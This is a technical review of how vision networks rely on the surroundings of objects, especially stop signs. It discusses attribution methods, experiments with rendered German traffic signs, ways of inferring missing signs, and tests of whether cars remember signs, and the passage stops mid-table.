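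The method removes pixels in small batches, each time choosing those that seem to matter least to the network's confidence. It then looks for a small set of the remaining pixels that keeps the confidence above a threshold. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed 9% of the pixels, on average, to stay at least 90% confident. In a sample of 1,000 images, these pixels were concentrated along the borders, although the labelled object is often near the centre. In images of a traffic light and a street sign, the selected pixels showed sky.

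MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* describes the network as using patterns of sky to classify traffic lights and street signs regardless of what else was in the image. This goes further than the evidence, because the traffic light and street sign are examples, with no count of how often the same thing happens. A set of pixels can also be enough to produce a classification even if the network didn't rely on those pixels when it had the whole image. One image may contain several sets that are each enough, perhaps including one on the sign itself.

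The search method also affects where the pixels lie. Carter and colleagues ran two searches on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. The faster one, which they had used on ImageNet, tended to select pixels near the edges, while the slower one produced different maps. The concentration of pixels along ImageNet's borders may therefore be partly due to the search method.

There is better evidence that a few scattered pixels carry real information. One CIFAR-10 network classified 94.8% of images correctly from a selected 5% of their pixels, compared with 95.2% from full images. Four people averaged 19% on the same kind of task, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, new networks trained and tested on only a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%, compared with 77.2% for a network using full images. But networks using a random 10% still reached 64.5%, which means much of the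 information is spread across the picture. The selection may also reveal part of the answer, because the original network's prediction guided it.

MIT EECS suggests using the method to check a stop-sign recogniser. If the smallest set of pixels that was enough for the network to recognise a stop sign showed a tree branch, the car might stop in the wrong places. Engineers would probably have to repeat the check for every new version of the network, because pixels that were enough for one CIFAR-10 network gave only 26 to 29% accuracy in others, including one that differed from it only in its random starting point.

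### Predictive patterns too faint to notice

An adversarial example is an image that has been changed too slightly for people to notice, but in a way that makes a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many such changes work because they alter faint patterns that do predict the label.

Their definition starts with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f(x) is any number calculated from an image x, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if

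average of y × f(x) > 0

which means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each image. The outline of a nearby stop sign would probably pass both tests. A faint texture could be useful without being robust, because an equally faint change can reverse it.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from such features alone. They altered each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting collection looks full of mistakes, such as a dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

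| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strictest test, because a network that relied only on visible shapes would score close to zero. If every dog in the training set is relabelled as a cat, such a network will label real dogs as cats. The tested network scored higher, so the faint patterns must often have outweighed the visible shapes.

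Later work disputes how widely this explanation applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the faint patterns are useful in general. According to *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), that paper found that they do much worse than robust features when networks learn without labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network instead of patterns in the data, a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues had left open. Some of these changes also mean something to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed the machine's label for most of the adversarial images at rates well above chance. These objections narrow the theory but don't change the accuracies in the table, which show that labelled training can teach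 a network to use patterns that people overlook.

Cameras and image-processing software also leave faint patterns in images. According to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), networks store traces of how an image was taken and processed, even when people cannot see the difference. These traces can improve or worsen predictions, depending on whether they correlate with the labels.

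### From photographs to driving cameras

Driving networks very probably also mix objects with their surroundings. This mixing appears in convolutional networks and transformers, and in both classifiers and detectors. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026), which tested how well networks match pictures of the same object, found that it affected smaller objects more, and a distant stop sign is very small in the image.

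The sizes of the losses do not apply to sign detectors, because the objects in these experiments were nearly half as wide as the picture, while a sign may be 10 pixels across, and choosing between 1,000 classes is a different task from detecting signs. A small sign should make a network more dependent on context, but a detector trained on many thousands of road scenes may be better at reading signs than a general classifier, and so need context less. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

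The shortcuts that ImageNet classifiers use may not transfer to driving networks either. Sky helps to separate traffic lights from coffeepots in ImageNet, but a forward-facing camera records sky in most outdoor frames, whether or not there is a sign, so sky would do little to predict one. A side road or a stop line is a more plausible shortcut for a driving network, because only some places have one.

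Camera traces could matter in a similar way. If every car in a fleet has the same camera and software, the traces are the same in every image and predict nothing. But if engineers add thousands of stop-sign images from a newer camera and few other images from it, the new camera's traces would predict a stop sign in training. They could cause false alarms once every car had that camera.

A car also has many frames in which to recognise a sign, so errors that come and go with small movements, like those in the elephant pictures, may cancel out over a few seconds. But an error caused by the layout of the junction is likely to last for the whole approach. Measuring how much a network relies on the surroundings of real signs requires a test that changes only the background, as one experiment with German traffic signs did.

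## An experiment that varied only the background of traffic signs

In ordinary photographs, a sign's background changes along with its lighting, wear and the camera angle, so the effect of the background alone is hard to measure. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by rendering traffic signs with computer graphics. They trained networks on signs in typical surroundings and on signs in random surroundings, then compared the networks' accuracy and how much the background seemed to influence their answers.

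### Six datasets

Sielemann and colleagues made six datasets, each with the same 82 classes of German sign (25 circular, 25 triangular, 25 rectangular and seven of other shapes). The classes include the stop sign and the other 42 classes in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a widely used collection of real photographs. Each dataset has 41,000 training images (500 per class) and 49,200 test images (600 per class).

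In three of the datasets, every sign appears where German traffic rules make it most likely. Wildlife warnings appear in the countryside and warnings about children appear in towns, while some signs can appear in either. In the other three, the background is random. The backgrounds come from 70 urban and 70 natural panoramas. Each group of three has one dataset with a frontal camera, one with moderate variation in camera angle and one with wide variation.

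The background is only a coarse clue because it shows only whether the sign is in a town or in the countryside. It can't help a network distinguish a left-curve warning from a right-curve warning, since both belong in the same places. The panoramas also light the scene, and 13 of the urban ones are night scenes, compared with four of the natural ones. So in the datasets with typical backgrounds, the light on the sign is also a weak clue to its class, and a network could use it without any background pixels.

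The rendered signs are fairly realistic. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025), who introduced the rendering method in *Synset Signset Germany*, trained a network on rendered signs and tested it on GTSRB's photographs. It classified 98.2% of them correctly, compared with 99.9% for a network trained on GTSRB itself.

The researchers trained three convolutional networks on each dataset: ConvNeXt-Small, the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny and an older design, ResNet50. They repeated the training three times from different random starting points and averaged the accuracies.

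### A consistent but very small effect

The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Small at its best point in training.

| Camera angle | Training backgrounds | Accuracy on typical test backgrounds | Accuracy on random test backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Typical | 99.88% | 99.80% |
| Frontal | Random | 99.87% | 99.83% |
| Moderate variation | Typical | 99.85% | 99.81% |
| Moderate variation | Random | 99.81% | 99.82% |
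| Wide variation | Typical | 99.37% | 99.32% |
| Wide variation | Random | 99.33% | 99.39% |

With frontal images, the network trained on typical backgrounds was 0.08 percentage points less accurate when the test backgrounds were random, a difference of about 40 of the 49,200 test images. Some of that loss may be unrelated to learned context, because the network trained on random backgrounds also did 0.04 points worse on random test backgrounds, and it could not have learned which signs go with which surroundings. Subtracting its loss leaves an effect of 0.04 points. The same calculation gives a positive effect for all nine combinations of network and camera angle, ranging from 0.04 to 0.11 points.

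Sielemann and colleagues made 18 comparisons, covering three networks, three camera settings and two points in training. Each comparison included four accuracies, one for each pairing of training and test backgrounds. In 16 of the 18, the lowest accuracy came from training on typical backgrounds and testing on random ones. Both exceptions used ResNet50 with wide camera variation.

Conversely, on typical test backgrounds, networks trained on typical backgrounds beat those trained on random ones in every comparison, though by no more than 0.04 points. The researchers ran a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of two groups many times to find how often chance produces such a large difference, and got a probability of 0.0001. That figure is probably too low, because the 54 pairs of results include two versions of each trained network, taken at different points in training, and these are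 not independent. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a difference that always goes the same way.

The small effect fits the odds calculation, in which a clear view of an octagon outweighs almost any prior. These signs are in the centre of the image and usually easy to see. Backgrounds had a much larger effect in ImageNet-OOC1k, but that test had many more classes and much lower accuracy.

### What an easy test can hide

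When a test is so easy that nearly every score is close to the maximum, differences between networks have little room to appear, which is called a ceiling effect. A network that already classifies 99.8% of signs correctly can gain at most 0.2 percentage points from context, and the background may not help with some of its remaining errors. The effect looks larger as a share of the errors. ConvNeXt-Small made about 59 mistakes on typical frontal backgrounds and 98 on random ones, an increase of two-thirds, although part of that increase also appears without learned context.

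Wide camera variation made the task harder, and the effect for ConvNeXt-Small grew from 0.04 to 0.11 points. The effect did not grow for ResNet50, so a harder task does not always increase the use of context. Sielemann and colleagues suggest adding rain, snow, fog and more objects that hide part of the sign.

A sign's distance could matter even more, because distant signs look smaller. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* measured how well networks match an object to others of its class when grey covers everything around it. Averaged over ten networks, accuracy fell to 20% of its original level for the smallest third of objects and to 80% for the largest third. A sign 10 pixels wide is closer in size to the smallest third, although matching household objects is a different task from reading signs.

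*ContextShift* tested five object detectors. Shrinking an object within its own scene increased the number of missed objects by an average of 106%, but shrinking removes detail as well as changing the object's relation to the scene. When the researchers kept the object the same and replaced the background with a different natural scene, misses rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false alarms fell by 33% to 61%.

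Every image in the German experiment contains a sign, and the network must choose one of 82 signs, with no option for "none". The experiment therefore measures how the background affects which sign the network reports. It cannot test whether an empty junction could make a network report a stop sign, or whether an unusual place could make it miss one.

### How Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM score an image

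Accuracy shows the effect of changing the background but not which pixels the network used. For that, Sielemann and colleagues used Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM to make attribution maps, which score how much each part of an image contributed to the network's output.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced Kernel SHAP, which hides parts of the image and records how the output changes. A part's effect can depend on which other parts are visible, so the method estimates the part's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages its effect over every order in which the parts could be revealed.

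An invented example with two parts, the sign and the background, shows the calculation.

| Visible parts | Network's probability for the correct sign |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Background only | 0.2 |
| Sign only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Revealing the sign first raises the probability by 0.5, and revealing it after the background raises it by 0.7. The sign's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.6. The background adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

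Sielemann and colleagues divided each image into a grid of 49 squares, each 32 pixels wide. There are more than 500 trillion ways to hide some squares and show the rest, so Kernel SHAP tested only a sample of 1,000. It then fitted a weighted linear regression to the results, and the coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

Most networks can't process an image with a piece missing, so the researchers set each hidden square to zero. According to Lundberg and Lee, replacing missing parts with a fixed value assumes that the parts of the input are independent of one another and that the network responds to them linearly. The first assumption fails for street scenes, where signs and junctions tend to occur together, and the second generally fails for neural networks. The choice of replacement value also affects the result. When *MorphoSHAP* (2026) compared several replacement values for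 a related method, black scored worse than grey, 0.786 against 0.875, mainly because of black's effect on satellite images.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, hides nothing. It uses the last convolutional layer, which consists of many feature maps, each a coarse grid showing where the network found a certain pattern. For each feature map, the method calculates how much the score for the chosen class would change if the values in the map changed slightly, and averages this over all positions. The average becomes the map's weight:

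attribution map = positive part of (weight 1 × feature map 1 + weight 2 × feature map 2 + …)

Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero because it is meant to show only evidence for the class. It needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, so it is much faster than repeatedly hiding parts of the image. In an example with a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps closely resembled those made by covering patches of the image.

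The method assumes that the effect of a tiny change shows how important a feature is. Reading the result as a map of the image also assumes that each position in the last layer represents the corresponding place in the image. The second assumption is doubtful for ResNet50 because its receptive field is more than twice as wide as the 224-pixel images in this experiment, so a highlight over the sign can include evidence from the background.

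### The pixel ratio

To summarise each map in one number, Sielemann and colleagues used the exact outline of the sign, which the rendering program supplies:

pixel ratio = positive attribution on the sign ÷ positive attribution in the whole image

In the invented example, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 would mean that all the positive attribution is on the sign. The formula leaves out negative values, so a background that counts against the correct answer does not lower the ratio. (One sentence in the paper describes the denominator as absolute values, which would include them, but its worked example uses positive values only.)

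The researchers calculated the ratio for 16,400 frontal test images with typical backgrounds. The next table shows how much lower it was for networks trained on typical backgrounds than for those trained on random ones. A negative number means the ratio was higher.

| Network | Camera angle in training | Drop with Kernel SHAP | Drop with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Frontal | 0.026 | −0.041 |
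| ConvNeXt-Small | Moderate variation | 0.021 | 0.039 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Wide variation | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Frontal | 0.017 | 0.128 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Moderate variation | 0.012 | 0.115 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Wide variation | 0.014 | 0.077 |
| ResNet50 | Frontal | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| ResNet50 | Moderate variation | 0.006 | −0.006 |
| ResNet50 | Wide variation | −0.003 | 0.004 |

With Kernel SHAP, training on typical backgrounds lowered the ratio by 0.0049 to 0.0257 in eight of nine cases, all except ResNet50 with wide camera variation. With Grad-CAM, it lowered the ratio by 0.0038 to 0.1284 in seven cases. Most of these differences are too large to come from the choice of test images. However, each ratio comes from a single trained network, so the margins of error don't cover variation between training runs.

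The ratios from the two methods often differ by more than the effect they are supposed to measure. For ResNet50 trained on random frontal backgrounds, the ratio was 0.74 with Kernel SHAP and 0.92 with Grad-CAM. For ConvNeXt-Small with frontal images, training on typical backgrounds raised the ratio with one method and lowered it with the other.

The ratio also does not measure the share of the decision that depends on context. ConvNeXt-Small had a Kernel SHAP ratio of 0.66 after training on random frontal backgrounds, which leaves about a third of the positive attribution on the background, even though the backgrounds in that training data carried no information about the sign's class.

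### Tracing the sign's outline

This is probably partly because a network needs background pixels to detect a sign's shape. An edge is a difference between neighbouring pixels, and at the edge of an octagon, one pixel is on the sign and the other is sky or leaves. If hiding the sky makes the octagon harder to recognise, Kernel SHAP attributes part of the network's output to the sky. The pixel ratio counts that part as attention to the background, even though the outline is a sign cue.

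Sielemann and colleagues tested this idea by training networks on signs of a single shape. If every sign is a triangle, the outline doesn't help tell them apart. For ConvNeXt-Small, the Kernel SHAP ratio was 0.03 to 0.07 higher than after training on all shapes, a bigger difference than changing the type of background made. This supports the explanation, but these networks also had to distinguish only 25 classes instead of 82, which may have changed the ratio in other ways.

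The researchers had also expected wider camera variation to draw attention to the sign's border, where the distortion is easiest to see, but the ratios showed no clear trend.

In *Synset Signset Germany*, the ratio for a network trained on GTSRB fell from 0.74 without motion blur to 0.63 with moderate blur and 0.58 with strong blur. The network may have used context more as the sign became harder to read. But motion blur also smears the sign's colours past its true edge, so some information about the sign ends up in pixels counted as background.

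In an attribution map of a stop sign, a bright ring around the octagon could mean that the network is recognising the shape correctly. A bright patch on the stop line would be better evidence that the network uses context, but it wouldn't prove that the network relies on a shortcut, because the line may be a reliable cue on the roads where the car drives.

### How maps can mislead

A map can also highlight something just because it stands out. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a faint watermark to some of the pictures. In one version, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so a network could use it as a shortcut. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help to tell them apart.

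The networks learned the shortcut. Their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attribution maps barely reflected this. The watermarked area received about twice the average attribution whether or not the watermark had been useful in training. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in attribution, while its usefulness explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues tested Gradient SHAP, a relative of Kernel SHAP, but not Kernel SHAP itself or Grad-CAM. In the German experiment, training on typical backgrounds similarly changed the ratio only slightly.

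The opposite problem arises when a network relies on something missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to use a red patch to tell sheep from cows. It mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, and Grad-CAM could not show why, because the patch was not in the picture. Similarly, if a network misses a stop sign because there is no stop line, a map of that image cannot highlight the missing line.

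These problems make even maps that highlight the sign hard to interpret. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM maps of strong convolutional networks highlight the digits, shapes and contours of signs. We would expect such maps from a network that relies on sign cues, but a few samples can't rule out that it also uses the surroundings.

### Finding context inside a detector

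Ordinary attribution maps are even less informative for object detectors, because they often resemble the box that the detector has drawn. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) makes a separate map for each feature inside the network. The method starts with the score for one detected object and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among the features in proportion to their contributions. To find out what a feature represents, the researchers look at the images in which it contributes most. One feature might respond to giraffe skin and another to waves.

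They then gave each feature a context score, the share of its positive attribution that falls outside the object's box. To check these scores, they altered the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measured how much each feature's contribution changed. The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 across the four models tested, so the context scores are useful but far from exact.

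In one image, features in the detector YOLOv6 that represent dogs contributed to its detection of a frisbee. When the researchers painted the dog out of the image, YOLOv6 no longer detected the frisbee. Turning off the dog features lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one.

A detector can rely on one object to recognise another much more than the reverse. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. Turning off the person features lowered the detector's surfboard scores more than turning off the surfboard features lowered its person scores. Nearly every stop sign has a pole but few poles carry a stop sign, so a detector might similarly need the pole to find the sign.

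The method Dreyer and colleagues used could help show whether features active around a stop sign's outline reflect its shape or its context, although they did not study stop signs. The network is using shape if those features respond to the octagon's edges, and context if they respond to white lines across the road. A single map of the whole image mixes the two kinds of feature.

### Erasing the sign

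In the frisbee example, an attribution map suggested that the dog mattered, and an edit tested whether it did. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for models as flexible as typical neural networks, attribution methods such as SHAP can in the worst case do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in one feature. A map may still be a good guide for a particular network, but the map alone can't show whether it is, which is a reason to test it. Changing the input repeatedly and recording the output can be more reliable.

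In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased one object at a time from photographs and filled the gap with plausible background. In one picture, the network's keyboard score was 4.67 with the keyboard erased, but 1.99 with the keyboard present and the monitors erased. If the network recognised keyboards by their appearance, the score should have been lowest with the keyboard erased.

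In 34% of cases across all classes, erasing some other object lowered the score more than erasing the object itself. For computer mice the figure was over 90%, even though the network detected mice well on ordinary images. In street scenes, erasing a car noticeably changed a second network's outline of the road in 21% of cases and of the sidewalk in 22%. These networks are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

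Whatever fills an erased area becomes part of the image and can itself affect the network. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* found that a grey background can act as misleading context. When the grey made a network fail to match an object, the network's description of that object had become closer to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of others in its class. Shetty and colleagues argue that their fills were not the main cause of the changes they saw, because erasing an object usually affected only a few specific classes.

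The most informative test for a stop sign would use four versions of the same scene: the original, one without the sign, one without the stop line and one with neither. If a detector still reports a stop sign after the sign is removed, it must be relying on the surroundings or on traces of the edit. If it misses the visible sign when only the line is removed, it needed the line to recognise the sign. Researchers have made similar edits to test driving models, but the results are harder to judge because a car may be right to stop at a junction even without the sign.

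## Knowing where to stop when no sign is visible

A car may have to stop at a junction where its cameras show no stop sign, perhaps because a lorry is blocking the view or a storm has blown the sign down. It can still work out where to stop from the rest of the scene, a map, or a memory of the sign from a few seconds earlier. These sources fail under different conditions, but a passenger can't tell from a smooth stop which one the car used.

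### Finding places where a sign is missing

Gupta, Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *CueCAn*, trained a network to find places where a road sign is missing. They wanted to help road authorities, not to steer a car, but the work is relevant to driving because the network has to identify these places from their surroundings.

The Missing Traffic Signs Video Dataset contains footage of roads in Asia, filmed from a moving car. It includes about 10,000 signs of more than 60 types, tracked from frame to frame. It also has 2,000 clips, with 135,000 frames in total, that show the cues for more than 20 types of sign without the signs themselves. These cues include a gap in the central reservation, a bus bay, a side road, a bend and stripes that slow traffic. Most are some distance from where the sign would stand, so the network has to learn both the cues and where the sign goes in relation to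 them.

The cues cover many sign types found on Indian roads, but Gupta and colleagues don't name stop signs among them, so their results don't measure how well a network can infer a stop sign. That may be harder, because a sharp bend almost certainly calls for a bend warning, while a side road may have a stop sign, a yield sign or nothing, depending partly on an engineer's decision that can't be seen in the shape of the road.

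Nobody has marked where the absent sign should stand in real clips of missing signs, so a network has no correct answer to train on. Gupta and colleagues created correct answers by using an image-editing network to paint over signs in ordinary frames. The painted-over area is the correct position. For the simpler task of deciding whether a frame contains a cue, they sampled 12,500 frames and divided them into four balanced sets.

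| | Sign visible | No sign visible |
|---|---|---|
| Cue visible | Original frames | Frames with the sign painted out |
| No cue visible | Signs without a cue in the frame, such as "school ahead" | Frames with neither |

Signs are equally common in frames with and without a cue, so detecting a sign doesn't help the network tell whether a cue is present. If every frame with a cue also had a sign, the network could learn to detect the sign and ignore the cue.

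However, the painting may have introduced its own shortcut. All the painted frames in these four sets contain a cue, so any trace of the editing predicts the label "cue". Painting out a random patch in the frames without cues would have removed that correlation.

### Filling in a row and subtracting it

Gupta and colleagues started with VGG-19, an older convolutional network, and added a unit to it at three depths. The unit relies on the assumption that a cue interrupts the scene. Sky and plain road look much like the sky and road next to them, but a row of stripes or a gap in a barrier does not. Each unit processes a layer's feature map in five steps:

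1. It shrinks the feature map by averaging neighbouring values.
2. It estimates each row from the rows above and below. A small filter does this, with the weights for the middle row fixed at zero so that a row can't contribute to its own estimate.
3. It estimates each column from the columns on either side in the same way.
4. It enlarges both estimates to the original size and subtracts each from the original feature map.
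5. It stacks the two differences with the original map, and a further convolution merges them into a map of the original size.

Suppose the values down one column of the map are 2, 2, 9, 2, 2, where the 9 comes from a stripe across the road. If the filter simply averages the rows above and below, its estimate for the stripe is 2, and subtracting leaves 7. On plain road, where every value is 2, subtracting leaves 0. The unit has made the stripe stand out without any label saying where it was. (A real unit learns its filter weights in training, and these figures are invented.)

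Receptive fields complicate this, because a stripe also affects the values next to it. The column might then be 2, 2, 6, 9, 6, 2, 2. The adjacent rows give an estimate of 6 for the stripe, so the difference shrinks to 3. Rows two steps away still give an estimate of 2 and a difference of 7. The best version of the network used these more distant rows at two of the three depths, with filters five rows high whose middle three rows were zero.

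The next table shows how well four versions detected cues. Precision is the share of detections that were real cues, recall is the share of real cues that the network detected, and the F-score is a kind of average of the two that is low if either is low.

| Network | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 alone | 94.77 | 87.45 | 90.96 |
| With units, filters of width 3 throughout | 94.87 | 93.96 | 94.41 |
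| With units, filters of widths 7, 5 and 3 | 92.48 | 90.99 | 91.73 |
| With units, best version | 97.96 | 93.22 | 95.53 |

The best version missed 6.8% of the cues, compared with 12.6% for VGG-19 alone. The VGG-19 baseline may be the more important result for driving networks. It reached an F-score of almost 91 with only a yes-or-no label for each frame, so a network can learn to detect such surroundings without a design that encourages it.

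### Locating the missing sign

Gupta and colleagues added a second stage to mark the pixels where the sign should stand. This network had a recall of 64.95. An earlier method for predicting where pedestrians might stand reached 47.75 on the same task, and one for finding missing kerb ramps reached 34.72. When the researchers replaced each marked patch with the smallest rectangle enclosing it, recall rose to 86.82 for their network and 71.41 for the pedestrian method.

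These recall figures are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include precision. A network that marked the entire image would have perfect recall. Drawing a rectangle around a patch can only add to the marked area, so it can raise recall but never lower it. In one failure, the network marked two places for a single gap in the central reservation.

The localisation test also used painted images, so a network could have found some positions from traces of the editing. The clips in which signs were really missing are a better test, and the network did badly on them. Gupta and colleagues ran it on the 2,000 clips with missing signs and 2,000 without missing-sign cues, using a second classifier to filter its predictions and a majority vote to decide each clip. Precision was 37.5 and recall 50, for an F-score of 42.85. If the test clips had the same even split, answering "missing" every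 time would have given an F-score of about 67.

Editing traces could explain part of the drop, but the researchers did not test for them. They noticed that predictions near the centre of the frame were often confusing because they came from cues far ahead of the car. The drop makes the success on painted images look much less useful for a car, which has to deal with unedited scenes.

### Recognising the junction instead of the sign

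A car that recognises the junction itself doesn't need to work out where a missing sign would stand. The chipmaker NVIDIA built WaitNet to recognise junctions. Cvijetic, in *DRIVE Labs*, describes it as a convolutional network that uses camera images to detect situations where a car must stop and wait, such as intersections, construction zones and toll booths.

WaitNet judges the scene as a whole, so it can still recognise an intersection from the crossing road when the stop sign is hidden. A system that detects stop signs, traffic lights and lane markings separately, then combines them with hand-written rules, can miss the whole intersection if it misses one stop sign. WaitNet also doesn't depend on a map that may be wrong or incomplete. According to Cvijetic, it detects most intersections up to 150 metres away and locates the stopping point at closer ones. That range is long enough for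 gentle braking, since a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 100 metres to stop if it slows by 2 metres per second every second.

Cvijetic gives no error rates and no results for intersections with their signs removed. Labelling whole scenes lets a network use many cues but doesn't ensure that it will. If almost every intersection in the training images had a sign or a traffic light, WaitNet could have learned to depend on those and might miss an intersection without them. Detecting an intersection is also not enough to determine whether the car should stop, since a driver on a main road passes many side roads without stopping.

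An older experiment provides more evidence on how well a network can read road layout. Seff and Xiao (2016), in *Learning from Maps*, collected a million Google Street View panoramas from the San Francisco Bay Area and used 150,000 of them in their reported tests. They took the correct answers from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. A program matched each panorama to the nearest road on the map and measured the distance to the next intersection. The network needed the map only for training and afterwards worked from a single image.

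Seff and Xiao labelled images within 30 metres of an intersection as "intersection" and images at least 100 metres away as "no intersection". They trained the network on images from the western part of the area and tested it on images from the eastern part. The network was right 88.3% of the time, compared with 94.7% for two volunteers who looked at 1,000 of the images. The test left out images taken between 30 and 100 metres from an intersection, where the answer is least clear, so accuracy on a continuous drive would probably be lower.

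A separate network estimated the distance to the centre of the intersection with an average error of 4.3 metres, compared with 7.8 for the volunteers. If the distances were spread evenly between 0 and 30 metres, always answering "15 metres" would give an average error of 7.5 metres, so the volunteers did about as well as a fixed guess. The network's lower error shows that it used information from the image. However, an error of 4.3 metres is still too large for choosing where to stop, because it could put the car in the path of crossing traffic.

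Stop signs probably contributed little to these results. The images were only 227 pixels wide and covered 100 degrees, so a sign 75 centimetres across would be two or three pixels wide at 30 metres. The road, buildings and markings provided much more information.

The same experiment shows a limit of inferring rules from scenery. Seff and Xiao trained another network to estimate speed limits, and its average error was 6.8 miles per hour, compared with 11.6 for the volunteers. On one road with a single lane in each direction, it predicted 30 miles per hour when the limit was 50. Seff and Xiao suggest that such a mismatch might mean the limit should be lower, much as Gupta and colleagues use cues to find missing signs. That could help a road authority, but a car has to obey the actual limit. Similarly, a junction's appearance indicates what drivers usually have to do at junctions like it, but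 a particular junction may be an exception.

### What a map adds

A map can record such exceptions, and it works when the cameras see nothing. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page from the Model S manual, describes a beta feature that uses cameras, GPS and map data. It runs alongside Traffic-Aware Cruise Control or Autosteer, which control speed and steering within a lane. The feature can stop the car at a junction but can't turn it, and the driver usually has to press the accelerator to continue, even at a green light. It is therefore a poor guide to Tesla software that drives through junctions by itself.

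The manual lists how the car should respond to different junctions without traffic lights.

| Junction | Intended response |
|---|---|
| Stop sign, with or without a road marking | Stops |
| Stop line or similar road marking, no sign | Stops |
| End of a T-junction, no sign or line, on the map | Stops |
| End of a T-junction, no sign or line, not on the map | May not stop |
| Straight across the top of a T-junction, no sign or line | Continues without slowing |

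A stop line alone is thus enough to make the car stop. At the end of a T-junction, the car doesn't even need the line if the map contains the junction. The road ends there, so the car has to slow down and turn with or without a sign. A map of the roads shows this even if it doesn't record individual stop signs. Tesla's *Stop Signs and Road Markings*, from a manual for Model X cars with an Autopilot stalk, has the same instructions for T-junctions and the same warning about those missing from the map.

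This qualifies Karpathy's 2020 remark that Tesla's cars had to work out every intersection as if for the first time, since the map helps with some intersections, at least in this feature. But the map does not reliably make up for a blocked camera. Tesla warns that even the latest map data lacks some stop signs and traffic lights, and that the car may ignore a junction hidden by a tree, a large vehicle, a hill or a curve.

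Maps also go out of date. Seff and Xiao show images of a stretch of Eddy Street in San Francisco that was one-way in 2009 and two-way in 2014. Their network classified both images correctly, but a car relying on a 2009 map would have had the wrong rule in 2014.

The odds calculation shows when to rely on the map more than the camera. Suppose 98 of every 100 stop signs on a map are still standing, which gives prior odds of 49 to 1 that any one of them is there. A parked van hides the spot where one should be. The image would look the same with or without the sign, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 98%. Then the van drives away, and the camera has a clear view of an empty verge. If that view is 1,000 times less likely when the sign is there than when it is missing, the odds fall to 49 to 1,000, a probability of about 5%.

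A detector would report no stop sign whether the sign is hidden or has been removed. A system that combines the detector with a map needs to determine whether the detector could have detected a sign at that spot. Otherwise it will either drive past hidden signs or keep stopping for signs that no longer exist.

### Remembering a sign after it disappears

A car often sees a sign clearly before something blocks it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether production cars keep such a sign in memory. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024 that recognise signs with a camera and display them to the driver. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and say only that the four came from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

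The researchers parked each car on the roof of a parking structure and showed it a roadside sign for 1 or 3 seconds. They hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove past the place where it had been. A car that had stored a stop sign would keep displaying it until the car passed that place. A stored speed limit would appear only after the car passed that place, because these cars show a new limit only after passing the sign. The researchers ran each combination of durations three times.

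| Car | Remembered the stop sign | Remembered the speed-limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | No | Does not recognise them |
| C2 | Yes | Yes |
| C3 | Does not recognise them | Yes |
| C4 | Does not recognise them | Yes |

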